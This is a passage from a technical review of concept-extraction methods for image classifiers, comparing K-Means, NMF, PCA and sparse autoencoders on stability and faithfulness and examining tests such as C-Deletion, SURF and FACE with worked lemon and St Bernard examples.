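Cosine similarity can also make K-Means and NMF look more stable than they are. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that vectors far from the origin have similar directions even if they represent different patterns. Suppose the average activations of a class are (10, 10) and two cluster centres are (11, 10) and (10, 11). The cosine between the centres is 0.995. Subtracting the average gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0. For DINOv2, a vision network, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.298 between K-Means centres before subtracting the mean and −0.001 afterwards. PCA normally works on centred data, so its cosine similarities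 would not be inflated in this way.

Part of K-Means's good score may therefore come from the average lemon. Reporting the similarity between unmatched concepts as well would help, since an average cosine of 0.92 between matched concepts means little if unmatched ones have a cosine of 0.90.

#### The "FID" figures

The "FID" column is also odd, because it should add little to the relative ℓ2 error, apart from giving less weight to large errors. All three methods reconstruct each activation as the closest point that their dictionary allows, provided that the NMF fit has converged. No other pairing of activations with reconstructions can therefore have a smaller average distance than pairing each activation with its own reconstruction. This means that the 1-Wasserstein distance, if computed in the full activation space with Euclidean distances, equals the average distance between an activation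 and its reconstruction.

On EfficientNetV2, however, NMF has a lower "FID" than PCA (0.38 against 0.47) despite its higher ℓ2 error. Large errors on a few images could explain some of the difference. The published figures could also come from an approximation, such as a separate distance for each activation.

#### Is NMF the best compromise?

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes a balance between the other two methods, and they use it for the rest of their paper. The table supports this choice well. NMF never has the worst score on its own on any metric. Its reconstruction error is within 0.03 of PCA's on every network, while that of K-Means is 0.11 or 0.12 higher than PCA's. NMF's stability is much closer to that of K-Means than to that of PCA.

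The case is weaker on sparsity. On ResNet50, 44% zeros with 20 concepts means a typical image uses about 11 of them, which is a lot to read for one photograph.

Which method is best also depends on how much each metric matters. A researcher who mainly wants stable concepts would prefer K-Means, and one who wants the lowest reconstruction error would choose PCA. The comparison also appears to use only one dictionary size. More concepts would lower the reconstruction error and might make the dictionary less stable, so the differences between methods could change with the number of concepts. NMF is a sensible default on this evidence, but the table doesn't show that it is the best choice in general.

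Fel and colleagues also ran the comparison at four depths of ResNet50, and the last layer tended to score best on the metrics. This supports cutting the network there.

### Images or crops

Fel and colleagues write that they used 16,000 images for each class, and Fel repeats the number in his thesis. No ImageNet class has more than about 1,300 training images, so the 16,000 images cannot all be different photographs.

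They are probably crops, as in CRAFT, and the caption of a figure about rabbits in the 2023 paper mentions crops. A 4 × 4 grid of slightly overlapping 64-pixel crops covers an image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for a ResNet50. Sixteen crops from each of 1,000 photographs would give 16,000. This is a guess, since neither the paper nor the thesis explains the number.

If the subsets contain 1,000 photographs each, any two subsets of a class of 1,300 must share at least 700. If they contain crops, two subsets can include different crops of the same photograph. In both cases the subsets may be much more alike than two fresh samples of lemon photographs. The stability score of 0.14 for NMF on ResNet50 is therefore probably better than a researcher would get with new photographs.

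### What instability does to prevalence and reliability

A concept's prevalence and reliability are measured for one vector in one dictionary, so nobody can check either figure if the concept splits or disappears in a second run.

Concepts from two runs may match fairly closely and still differ in how much they affect a logit. A stability score of 0.14 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.86, or an angle of about 31 degrees. Suppose a layer has two activations, with weights of 1 and −1 in the lemon logit. In the first run a concept is (1, 0), so one unit of it adds 1 to the logit. In the second run the matching concept is (0.86, 0.51), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the first, but one unit of it adds only 0.35. The concept could be dominant in most lemons in the first run and in very few in the second.

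The average stability over all concepts can also be too pessimistic. A dictionary might score poorly because ten concepts that are never dominant change between runs, even though the two that account for nearly all of the prevalence reappear in every run. It would be more useful to report, for each concept, how closely it matches its counterpart in other runs and how much its prevalence varies between runs.

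### Sparse autoencoders

The 2023 comparison is now mostly of historical interest because it leaves out sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Fel and colleagues included SAEs in their general formula but trained only one small SAE, with ten concepts, for the figure about rabbits.

In *Archetypal SAE* (ICML 2025), Fel and colleagues compared several SAEs with older methods on five vision networks, including ResNet50. They trained each dictionary on all of ImageNet instead of one class at a time. They replaced ordinary NMF, which needs non-negative activations, with two variants. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the concept vectors but not in the coefficients, while Convex-NMF makes each concept a weighted average of real activations.

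Of the SAEs, the vanilla version penalizes the size of the coefficients, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest ones, and JumpReLU removes those below a learned threshold. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts and about 90% of the coefficients at zero:

| Method | R² (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) | OOD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
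| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

These numbers are not comparable with those from 2023. R² is the share of the variation around the average activations that the dictionary explains. Stability is now the average cosine itself, so higher is better, and the pairing allows for opposite signs. The four runs used to measure stability had the same data and differed only in their random training seed. The OOD score measures how far the concept vectors, rather than the reconstructions, are from real activations.

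The three standard SAEs reconstruct the activations much better than the NMF variants but are far less stable. Fel and colleagues interpret an average cosine of about 0.5 as a first sign that only half of the concepts reappear in a second run and the rest are new. The average alone can't establish this, because it would be the same if every concept reappeared with a cosine of 0.5. In one example that supports their concern, the second most important concept for rabbits in a TopK dictionary had a cosine of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another run.

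They also report the highest cosine similarity between any concept in one dictionary and any concept in the other. It is at least 0.993 for all six methods, so we can infer almost nothing about a dictionary of 2,000 concepts from a single well-matched pair.

#### The Archetypal SAE

An Archetypal SAE restricts each concept to a weighted average of real activations. With C for a matrix of reference points and D for the dictionary, one concept per row, the rule is

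D = WC

where every entry of W is zero or more and each row adds up to 1. Using all the activations as reference points would be impractical, because DINOv2 produces over 250 million of them from ImageNet, one for each patch of each image. Fel and colleagues therefore summarize them with 32,000 K-Means centres. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each concept, with a limit on its length, and this lets it reconstruct the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

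It also did better on two further tests. On ResNet50 with 32,000 concepts, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest concept was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a TopK SAE. This similarity matters for importance scores because a concept at right angles to the class weights adds nothing to the logit.

The other test used collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked, for each object, whether a single concept could indicate its presence. On ResNet50, the relaxed version reached 96% accuracy, compared with 82% for TopK. The gap is large, but both scores look inflated. If there are 20 possible objects and each collage contains four, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time.

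Fel and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for stability. They prove that if two data matrices A and A′ differ by at most ε, the dictionaries D and D′ satisfy

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

The second term does not shrink as the datasets become more alike. With identical data, ε is zero, but the bound still allows the dictionaries to differ by 2√k‖A‖. Any two dictionaries made of averages of the same data satisfy that limit, however different their concepts are. The theorem therefore does not explain why two runs should agree, so the case for stability depends on the experiments.

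#### Shared starting points

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the experiments do not show it either. In the published code, every Archetypal SAE run starts with the same K-Means centres as its concepts, so any two dictionaries are identical before training. The TopK SAEs start from different random vectors. The Archetypal SAEs may therefore agree after training because they stayed close to their shared starting point.

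To test this, they used DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, subtracted the mean, and measured the distance between matched concepts in two runs, where a lower distance means more stability. An ordinary TopK SAE with random starts had a distance of 0.433, and the Archetypal SAE had 0.243. A TopK SAE that started from the K-Means centres had 0.068, and it also reconstructed the activations better than the Archetypal SAE. In this test, the shared start was enough to produce the stability, and the archetypal constraint reduced it.

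They also trained both kinds of SAE on a small language model, Pythia-160m, from different random starts. After 50 million tokens (short pieces of text), the average distance from a concept to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.17 for TopK and 0.35 for the archetypal version. Independent runs moved closer together during training, but more slowly with the archetypal constraint.

This is strong evidence against the original explanation, though it comes from one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training settings. The critique does not affect the results on class weights and collages, since neither test compares two runs.

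A shared starting point is still useful in practice, because two laboratories that begin with the same centres and use the same data should get similar dictionaries, and so similar prevalences. But their agreement would be weak evidence that the concepts are really in the network, since a different set of centres might have led both laboratories to different concepts. Two runs that start from different centres and end up with the same concepts are much better evidence. The same question applies to the 2023 table, since NMF also needs a starting point, and Fel and colleagues describe varying the images but not the starting point.

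#### Stability of single concepts

Recent work on language models examines which concepts recur, not only their average stability. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a large stable group of concepts and a smaller but significant unstable group across several models and dictionary sizes. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group almost disappeared. The paper also warns that automatic methods can produce plausible explanations for concepts that do not recur.

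Running an SAE many times takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and Flint (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that six easily computed statistics from a single run predict which concepts in TopK SAEs are stable. The best single predictor was how crowded a concept's neighbourhood is, and concepts in denser regions were more likely to be stable. Some of this could come from how concepts are matched between runs, because a concept with many close neighbours is more likely to have a similar concept in another run.

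In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung also propose tying the part of the SAE that detects a concept to the vector that represents it. They report higher stability across seeds on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to image classifiers. The comparison with random weights would be easy to repeat on a ResNet50. If an untrained network produced lemon concepts as stable as those from a trained one, their stability would reflect regularities in the photographs and would not show that the classifier had learned anything about lemons.

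## Judging whether the explanation matches the classifier

A concept can reappear in every run of an extraction method and still get the wrong importance score. Prevalence and reliability depend on that score because it determines which concept is dominant in an image, and images are grouped by dominant concept. In the invented class of 200 lemons, suppose a faulty score moved the 12 misclassified peel images into the wedge group. The reliability of peel would rise from 92% to 100%, and that of wedge would fall from 90% to 64%, although the classifier had not changed. Before trusting a dominant concept, a researcher should therefore check that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reproduces what the classifier computes.

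An explanation can fail to match the classifier at two steps. The extraction method replaces the real activations with rebuilt ones, which may produce a different logit. The importance method then divides the resulting logit among the concepts, and may divide it badly. Most tests in use check only one of these steps.

### Removing and adding concepts

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests from research on heatmaps. All three start from the rebuilt activations uVᵀ and change the coefficients. C-Deletion removes the concepts of an image one at a time:

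1. Compute the class's logit from the rebuilt activations.
2. Set the coefficient of the concept with the highest importance score to zero and compute the logit again.
3. Continue with the next highest score until no concepts are left.
4. Plot the logit against the number of concepts removed and measure the area under the curve.

If the scores are right, the first removals do the most damage and the curve drops quickly, so a small area is better.

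C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts, beginning with the highest score. Here a large area is better. (The main text of the paper gives the order as increasing importance, but the proofs in its appendix insert the most important concept first, which is the only order that fits.)

C-μFidelity removes several concepts at once. Choose a number m and draw sets S of m concepts. For each set, add up the importance scores of its concepts, and measure how far the logit falls when all their coefficients are zero. C-μFidelity is the Pearson correlation between these two numbers over the sets:

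μF = corr( Σ_{i in S} φ_i , g(uVᵀ) − g(u′Vᵀ) )

where u′ is u with the coefficients in S set to zero. A value of 1 means that the scores predict the drops perfectly, apart from a change of scale or an added constant.

Photograph 1 from the three-photograph example shows how the tests work. Its concepts contributed 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to the lemon logit, and these coefficients would produce those contributions:

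| | Coefficient u_i | Effect of one unit, v_iᵀw | Contribution u_i v_iᵀw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peel | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Wedge | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Pile | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the constant at zero, the rebuilt logit is 4.5. A researcher who scores concepts by their contribution removes peel, then wedge, then pile. The logit falls to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the area under that curve is 4.25. If the researcher scores them by the plain gradient (the middle column), wedge goes first, then peel, then pile. The logit then falls to 3.5, 0.5 and 0, and the area is 6.25.

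For C-μFidelity with m = 2, there are three possible sets. Removing peel and wedge lowers the logit by 4.0, removing peel and pile by 3.5, and removing wedge and pile by 1.5. The contributions in each set add up to exactly these drops, so the correlation between the sums and the drops is 1. The gradients for the same sets add up to 3.0, 1.5 and 2.5, which gives a correlation of 0.

C-Insertion is 9.25 for the contributions and 7.25 for the gradients. In both cases the deletion and insertion areas add up to 13.5, because at the last layer the logit left after removing any set of concepts and the logit from that set alone always have the same sum. If the curves show logits, C-Insertion therefore adds no information to C-Deletion at this layer.

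### Why several methods get a perfect score at the last layer

Fel and colleagues prove that the importance methods Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE get the best possible result on all three tests at the penultimate layer.

The proof for C-μFidelity is short. The logit of the rebuilt activations is the constant b plus the concepts' contributions, so setting the coefficients in S to zero lowers it by the sum of u_i v_iᵀw over S. For Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline and Occlusion, φ_i is u_i v_iᵀw. The sum of the scores and the drop are then the same number for every set, and the correlation is 1. (If all the drops are equal, the correlation is undefined.)

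RISE needs one more step. With T for the sum of all the concepts' contributions, its score at this layer is φ_i = b + ½T + ½u_i v_iᵀw. Over a set of m concepts, the scores add up to

m(b + ½T) + ½ × (the drop in the logit)

Every set has the same m, so the first term is a constant. Halving a list of numbers and adding a constant does not affect its correlation with the original list, so the result is again 1.

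The proof for RISE fails if the sets differ in size. In photograph 1, the RISE scores are 3.75 for peel, 2.75 for wedge and 2.5 for pile. Wedge and pile total 5.25, more than peel, but removing them both lowers the logit by only 1.5, while removing peel lowers it by 3.0.

For C-Deletion and C-Insertion, Fel and colleagues use the theory of matroids, which describes problems that can be solved by taking the best remaining item at every step, but a simpler argument is enough here. After j concepts are removed, the logit is the total minus their contributions, so it is lowest when those are the j largest contributions. Removing concepts from largest to smallest contribution therefore gives the lowest possible logit at every step, and so the smallest area.

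These two tests depend only on how the concepts are ranked, so Sobol indices also do as well as possible if no contribution is negative. However, the theorem's general condition is slightly too loose. It requires only that a concept with a larger contribution never has a lower score. VarGrad meets this condition at this layer because it gives every concept a score of zero, even though it does not rank the concepts at all. The condition should also rule out ties between concepts with different contributions.

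#### The result holds for any dictionary

These proofs hold even if the columns of V are random vectors and the coefficients are arbitrary numbers, because the tests compare the scores with the rebuilt logit, not with the classifier's real logit.

In the St Bernard example, the real activations are (1.1, 4.0, 0.9) and the weights are 3, 0.1 and 2, so the real logit is 5.5. Suppose a dictionary contains only the concepts (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It leaves out the first activation, which contributes 3.3 of the 5.5, so the rebuilt logit is 2.2. Removing either concept still lowers the rebuilt logit by exactly its score, 0.4 or 1.8. All three tests therefore give the best possible result, although the explanation leaves out most of the reason for the classifier's answer.

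A C-μFidelity of 1 at the last layer therefore checks only the arithmetic of the importance scores, not the concepts. The areas do vary between dictionaries, but not necessarily because the dictionaries differ in faithfulness. Suppose two dictionaries both rebuild a logit of 4.5 exactly, one from contributions of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the other from 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. Their deletion areas are 4.25 and 6.55. The first scores better only because it puts more of the logit into one concept.

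The tests are more useful earlier in the network, where the importance methods can disagree and none has a guarantee. Fel and colleagues ran eight methods at four depths of a ResNet50, averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes, and found that the scores were generally more faithful closer to the network's output. This is a good reason to compute importance at the last layer, but some of the poor results at earlier layers could come from the unrealistic activations that removal creates.

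### Comparing the rebuilt answer with the real one

Zhang and colleagues test the first of the two steps, the replacement of the real activations. Their test for ICE rebuilds an image's activations from its concepts, runs the rest of the network on them, and compares the outcome with the classifier's own. It produces two numbers. One is the share of images for which both give the same label. The other is the relative error of the class's logit, with y for the real logit and ŷ for the rebuilt one:

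Σ|y − ŷ| / Σ|y|

where both sums run over the images. The procedure that turns an explanation back into class scores is called a surrogate. In this test it consists of the reconstruction and the last part of the network.

They fitted dictionaries for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for the 200 classes of CUB, a collection of bird photographs. PCA matched the ResNet50 classifiers best on both measures, and K-Means did worst. NMF was close to PCA but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. In the label test, the surrogate had to choose among only the top five classes instead of 1,000, which made the test easier.

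Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate explanation will sometimes be wrong. For high-stakes uses, they suggest discarding the end of the original network and using the approximation as the classifier. The explanation would then match the classifier exactly, but accuracy would fall by 2–5% with 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA.

This test would catch the bad St Bernard dictionary, because 2.2 is far from 5.5. But it does not use the importance scores, so a good reconstruction gives a good result even if someone has shuffled the scores among the concepts.

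Later work still uses similar fidelity scores. *TraNCE* (2025), which presents a non-linear method for explaining image networks, averages fidelity with a measure of consistency called coherence and calls the result "Faith". For ICE with NMF on chihuahuas, a fidelity of 93.6% and a coherence of 99.5% give a Faith score of 96.5%. Coherence is usually higher than fidelity, so the average makes an explanation look more faithful than fidelity alone would.

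#### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether a set of concepts contains enough information to recover the right class. They measure how strongly each concept is present in an image, then train a small network to turn those measurements back into activations, which go through the rest of the classifier. The completeness score is

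(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

If the classifier is right 80% of the time, chance is 10% and the concepts give 66%, completeness is 56/70, or 0.8.

One of their examples shows why concepts should be scored as a set. Suppose each of m features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Anyone who knows all the features except one can do no better than guess, so the completeness of those m − 1 concepts is zero. Adding the last one raises it to 1. Their method, ConceptSHAP, divides the credit among the concepts using Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises completeness when it joins the set, over every order in which the concepts could be added.

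Completeness compares the classifier and the surrogate with the true labels rather than with each other, so it can miss large disagreements between them. If the classifier gets only the first 80 of 100 images right and the surrogate gets only the last 80 right, completeness is 1, but they give different answers for 40 images. A surrogate that was right more often than the classifier would score above 1.

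Training the small network also takes time, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out. For a single yes-or-no concept and a classifier with two classes, the paper gives a formula that avoids the training. The formula gives the highest accuracy possible when guessing the classifier's answer from the concept alone. Suppose half the images show peel, and the classifier answers "lemon" for 90% of these and 30% of the others. Guessing "lemon" only when there is peel would match the classifier's answer 80% of the time.

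Importance scores play no part in the completeness test either. ConceptSHAP computes them afterwards from the completeness of different sets.

### SURF

Kumar and Ahuja designed SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness; CVPR 2026) to test the concepts and their importance together. They argue that a surrogate should be simple, because it represents the calculation a person has to do to get from the explanation to the classifier's answer. If that calculation needs another neural network, the explanation has left the hard part unexplained. They also want the surrogate to use everything in the explanation and to be accurate for all classes, not only the predicted one.

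At the last layer, SURF computes the logit of class c with a weighted sum:

ŷ_c = α_{c,1}u_{c,1} + … + α_{c,k}u_{c,k}

Here u_{c,i} is the coefficient of the i-th concept in the dictionary for class c, and α_{c,i} is the importance that the method gives to this concept for the class. There is nothing to train. The real last layer has the same form. (In their check of the measure, Kumar and Ahuja add the classifier's constant back afterwards.)

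If α_{c,i} is v_iᵀw, each term of the sum is the score u_i v_iᵀw, and the total is the logit of the rebuilt activations. SURF's surrogate then gives the same result as ICE's. The two surrogates differ only if a method uses a different importance score.

SURF reports two errors. The logit error is the average of |y_c − ŷ_c| over all images and classes. The probability error first turns both sets of logits into probabilities, p and p̂, and then computes for each image

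½ × (|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …)

with one term per class, averaged over the images. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If the classifier gives lemon 0.7, orange 0.2 and tennis ball 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2, because a fifth of the probability is on the wrong class.

Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because either can be misleading on its own. If a surrogate adds 10 to every logit, the logit error is 10 but the probabilities are exactly right. A surrogate can also get the logits for the many unlikely classes badly wrong and still have a low probability error, because it gets the top class right.

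#### The randomisation check

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, so these measures cannot be checked against it directly. Kumar and Ahuja therefore built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. The first explanation is perfect and has one concept per class. Each concept is the direction of that class's weight vector, and its importance is the vector's length. The second explanation keeps the directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. In the third, both the directions and the importances are random.

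| Explanation | ICE's test: top-1 agreement | SURF: top-1 agreement | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Top-1 agreement is the share of images for which the surrogate and the classifier choose the same class. With random importances, ICE's test still gives 100% agreement and zero error because the test does not use the importances, whereas SURF's probability error rises from 0 to 0.862.

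The original ConceptSHAP surrogate agreed with the classifier on 9% of images when given the perfect explanation and on 97.6% when given the fully random one, although its logits in the random case were off by 168 on average. The 9% may reflect failed training more than a flaw in the idea of completeness, because the perfect explanation contains everything needed to recover the logits. The 97.6% is a serious problem because it shows that a trained surrogate can produce the right labels from meaningless concepts.

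SURF's probability error is high even though 97.5% of the labels are right. Much of this error could come from the scale of the logits. Suppose one class has a logit of 10 and the other 100 classes have 0, so the top class has a probability of 99.5%. If the surrogate shrinks the 10 to 2, the same class is still on top, but its probability is only 7%, and the probability error is 0.93. Scale doesn't explain all of the error, because the random importances also scrambled the order of the classes. The rank correlation between the classifier's and the surrogate's outputs fell from 1 to 0.13.

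The check proves that ICE's test cannot detect wrong importance scores, but it doesn't show that SURF can detect a wrong dominant concept. Each class has only one concept, which is dominant whatever its importance, so every prevalence is 100% in all three explanations. Checking dominance would require several concepts per class, with the importances shuffled among them.

### The Caltech-101 benchmark

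Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven extraction methods, again with the Caltech-101 ResNet-50. They used each method to extract five concepts per class from the training images, then scored the results on test images with SURF.

| Method | Top-1 agreement | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
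| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

The seventh method, CDISCO, uses singular value decomposition and did worst on every measure. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as the 0.883 of the fully random explanation. Even with the sparse autoencoder, about a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes.

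Top-1 agreement hides most of these differences. It barely changes from ICE to the sparse autoencoder, while the probability error falls by more than two thirds. A paper that reported only agreement could make all four methods look nearly perfect.

The ranking of the methods partly depends on the network. The sparse autoencoder again had the lowest probability error on a VGG11 (0.567) and an InceptionV3 (0.226). But its top-1 agreement was 62.4% on the VGG11, where ICE reached 93.7%, and 72.0% on the InceptionV3, where MCD reached 89.1%. The 0.195 on the ResNet-50 is therefore not typical of sparse autoencoders.

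Adding concepts does not reliably help. For CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, it reduced SURF's errors only slightly or increased at least one of them. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD did better than MCD only when both had few concepts, which qualifies the advantage it had in its own deletion test.

#### How much of the error comes from the importance scores

Kumar and Ahuja used CRAFT with its own importance scores, the Sobol indices. These are shares of variance between 0 and 1, so they can rank concepts, but they weren't designed to be multiplied by coefficients and summed to give a logit.

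In the St Bernard example, the head and the grass contribute 5 and 0.4 to a rebuilt logit of 5.4. If the Sobol indices come from this one photograph, they are 0.994 and 0.006. SURF's rule multiplies them by the coefficients, 1 and 4, which gives a logit of 1.02. This surrogate logit is badly wrong, but the indices still correctly rank the head first. CRAFT's error of 0.878 is therefore a fair criticism of anyone who presents Sobol indices as weights, but much weaker evidence against a prevalence computed from NMF concepts and Integrated Gradients, the combination Fel and colleagues used.

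Sobol indices probably also explain a poor result in a second task, in which a MobileNetV2 predicted whether faces had certain attributes. CRAFT's surrogate was right for 19.6% of the attributes, while coin flips would be right for 50%. Neither the indices nor NMF's coefficients can be negative, so CRAFT's weighted sum can't be negative either. Unless a constant term lowers the sum, the surrogate would predict that every attribute is present, but most faces lack most of the attributes.

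ICE also uses NMF, but it scores importance with the TCAV gradient, which is v_iᵀw at the last layer. If the benchmark used this form, the importance scores add no error, so ICE's probability error of 0.628 comes entirely from the reconstruction.

#### All classes or one

CRAFT and ICE fit a separate dictionary to each class, using only images of that class. SURF needs a logit for every class, so it has to describe each lemon with the dictionaries for orange, tennis ball and every other class, even though those dictionaries were not meant for lemons. Kumar and Ahuja name this as one of two main reasons for the large errors. The other is that most of the methods are not designed to reproduce the logits, while MCD and HU-MCD reproduce them only with a residual that cannot be shown to a user and that SURF leaves out.

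The sparse autoencoder has an advantage here because all 101 classes share its 505 concepts, while CRAFT splits the same number into five per class. Kumar and Ahuja let the autoencoder use only five concepts at a time, but it can choose any five for each image. CRAFT has to use the same five orange concepts whenever it describes an image as an orange, even if the image shows a lemon.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the explanation is for. Explaining why the classifier answered "lemon" and not "orange" requires both logits, so large errors on the orange logit are a failure. Measuring prevalence only requires comparing contributions to the lemon logit, using the lemon dictionary on images of the lemon class. A method could therefore have a high SURF error because of the other 100 classes and still rank the lemon concepts correctly.

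A narrower check would suit prevalence better. It would add the importance scores and the constant b for each image of the class, then compare the sum with the real lemon logit. This is ICE's logit test with the importance scores included. If the gap between the sum and the logit is larger than the dominant concept's score, a pattern outside the dictionary may contribute more than any concept in it.

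SURF in its present form also works only at the last layer, because at earlier layers the logit is not a weighted sum of the activations. This is a modest limitation here, because the usual procedure for measuring prevalence cuts the network at the penultimate layer. ICE's reconstruction test works at any layer, since it runs the rest of the network.

### Training the concepts to match the predictions

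Instead of testing for faithfulness afterwards, an extraction method can aim for it from the start. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a second term to NMF that compares the classifier's predictions before and after the reconstruction. Their method, FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), chooses non-negative U and V to minimise

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p‖q)

where p holds the class probabilities from the real activations and q those from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p_c log(p_c / q_c) over the classes. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much the predictions count compared with the activations.

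The argument for the extra term is that a small error in the activations can cause a large error in the network's output if it lies in a direction with large weights. Bhusal and colleagues demonstrate this with a ResNet-34 and images that it had classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network recognised only 40% of the images in the class "train". With FACE's reconstructions, it recognised all the images in every class they tested. For "English springer", a breed of dog, all the methods preserved the label, but CRAFT's and ICE's reconstructions gave quite different probabilities.

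A low KL divergence also limits SURF's type of probability error, half the sum of |p_c − q_c|, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. FACE's average divergence on ImageNet with the ResNet-34 was 0.220, so the average probability error of its reconstructions was at most 0.33. This bound covers only the reconstructions, because its calculation doesn't use the importance scores.

The main comparison used 25 concepts and Sobol indices, and averaged over 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the ResNet-34:

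| Method | Squared reconstruction error | KL divergence | C-Insertion | C-Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

Bhusal and colleagues define C-Deletion differently from Fel and colleagues. They plot accuracy instead of the logit and measure the area over the curve, so higher values are better. FACE also did best on KL divergence, C-Insertion and C-Deletion with a MobileNetV2, and on two other datasets, COCO and CelebA.

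ICE has the lowest reconstruction error in the table and the highest divergence, which supports the argument that rebuilding the activations well is not enough to match the classifier. However, FACE's improvement over CRAFT is small on this network, from 0.240 to 0.220, and much larger on MobileNetV2, from 0.400 to 0.221.

The large gains on C-Deletion are harder to interpret. A dictionary gets a better deletion score if it puts most of the class's logit into a few concepts, as in the example with contributions of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. FACE seems to do this, since its importance scores were the most unequal of the three, with a Gini index of 0.895 compared with 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.537 for ICE. The rise in C-Deletion from 0.752 to 0.891 may therefore mean that FACE's explanations are more concentrated, which is useful to a reader, but not necessarily more faithful.

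A small λ, such as 10⁻⁵, improved both deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet and COCO, while values of 1,000 or more made them much worse. On CelebA, where the classifier had only four classes, the scores kept improving up to about 10⁵. Anyone who uses FACE on a new dataset has to tune λ again. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people still understand the concepts after the change.

### Consequences for prevalence and reliability

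Reliability is calculated from the real classifier's predictions on the real images, so errors in a dictionary, a surrogate or an importance score can't change those predictions. Even if the importance scores were random, the sum of prevalence times reliability over all concepts would still equal the classifier's accuracy on the class.

Bad scores change which images are averaged to calculate a concept's reliability. If images were assigned to groups at random, every concept's reliability would tend towards the accuracy of the whole class, which is 86.5% in the invented example. If only half of the 20 pile images belonged in that group, with an accuracy of 40%, and the other half were ordinary lemons with an accuracy of 86.5%, the measured reliability would be about 63%. Random errors in the scores therefore tend to make a weak concept look more reliable than it is.

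They can also create one if they mostly affect misclassified images, like the 12 peel images that moved to wedge. This is plausible, since the dictionary may also be bad at describing images that confuse the classifier. The FACE results cannot rule it out, because Bhusal and colleagues used only images that the network had classified correctly. A researcher could compare the missing part of the logit in correctly classified and misclassified images. If it is much larger in the misclassified ones, the low reliabilities deserve less trust.

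Prevalence has no comparable check because it is computed entirely from the scores. The most direct threat to it is that different dictionaries can disagree about the most important concept. For rabbits, Bhusal and colleagues found that CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. For people with grey hair, the top concept was the hair according to CRAFT, the forehead according to ICE and facial features according to FACE. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's answer to be what the model relies on. FACE has the strongest claim of the three because its reconstructions best preserve the predictions, but other dictionaries could preserve them equally well and rank different concepts first.

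Two explanations can both have a SURF error of zero and still disagree about which concept is dominant. Suppose two concepts, peel and yellow, have the same coefficient in every lemon. Importances of 3 for peel and 1 for yellow then give the same logit as 1 for peel and 3 for yellow, so both explanations have the same SURF error. Yet peel has a prevalence of 100% in the first explanation and 0% in the second. Explanations are similarly hard to distinguish when concepts usually occur together, as peel and yellow do in real lemons. To separate the two concepts, a researcher needs images in which one appears without the other, such as green lemons or yellow balls.

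## Judging whether people can recognise the concepts

People chose the name "pile of round, yellow objects" by looking at pictures. The concept's prevalence and reliability would be the same if people had called it "number 3". But the obvious conclusion from the lemon result, that the classifier has trouble with piles of lemons, is correct only if the name describes the concept accurately.

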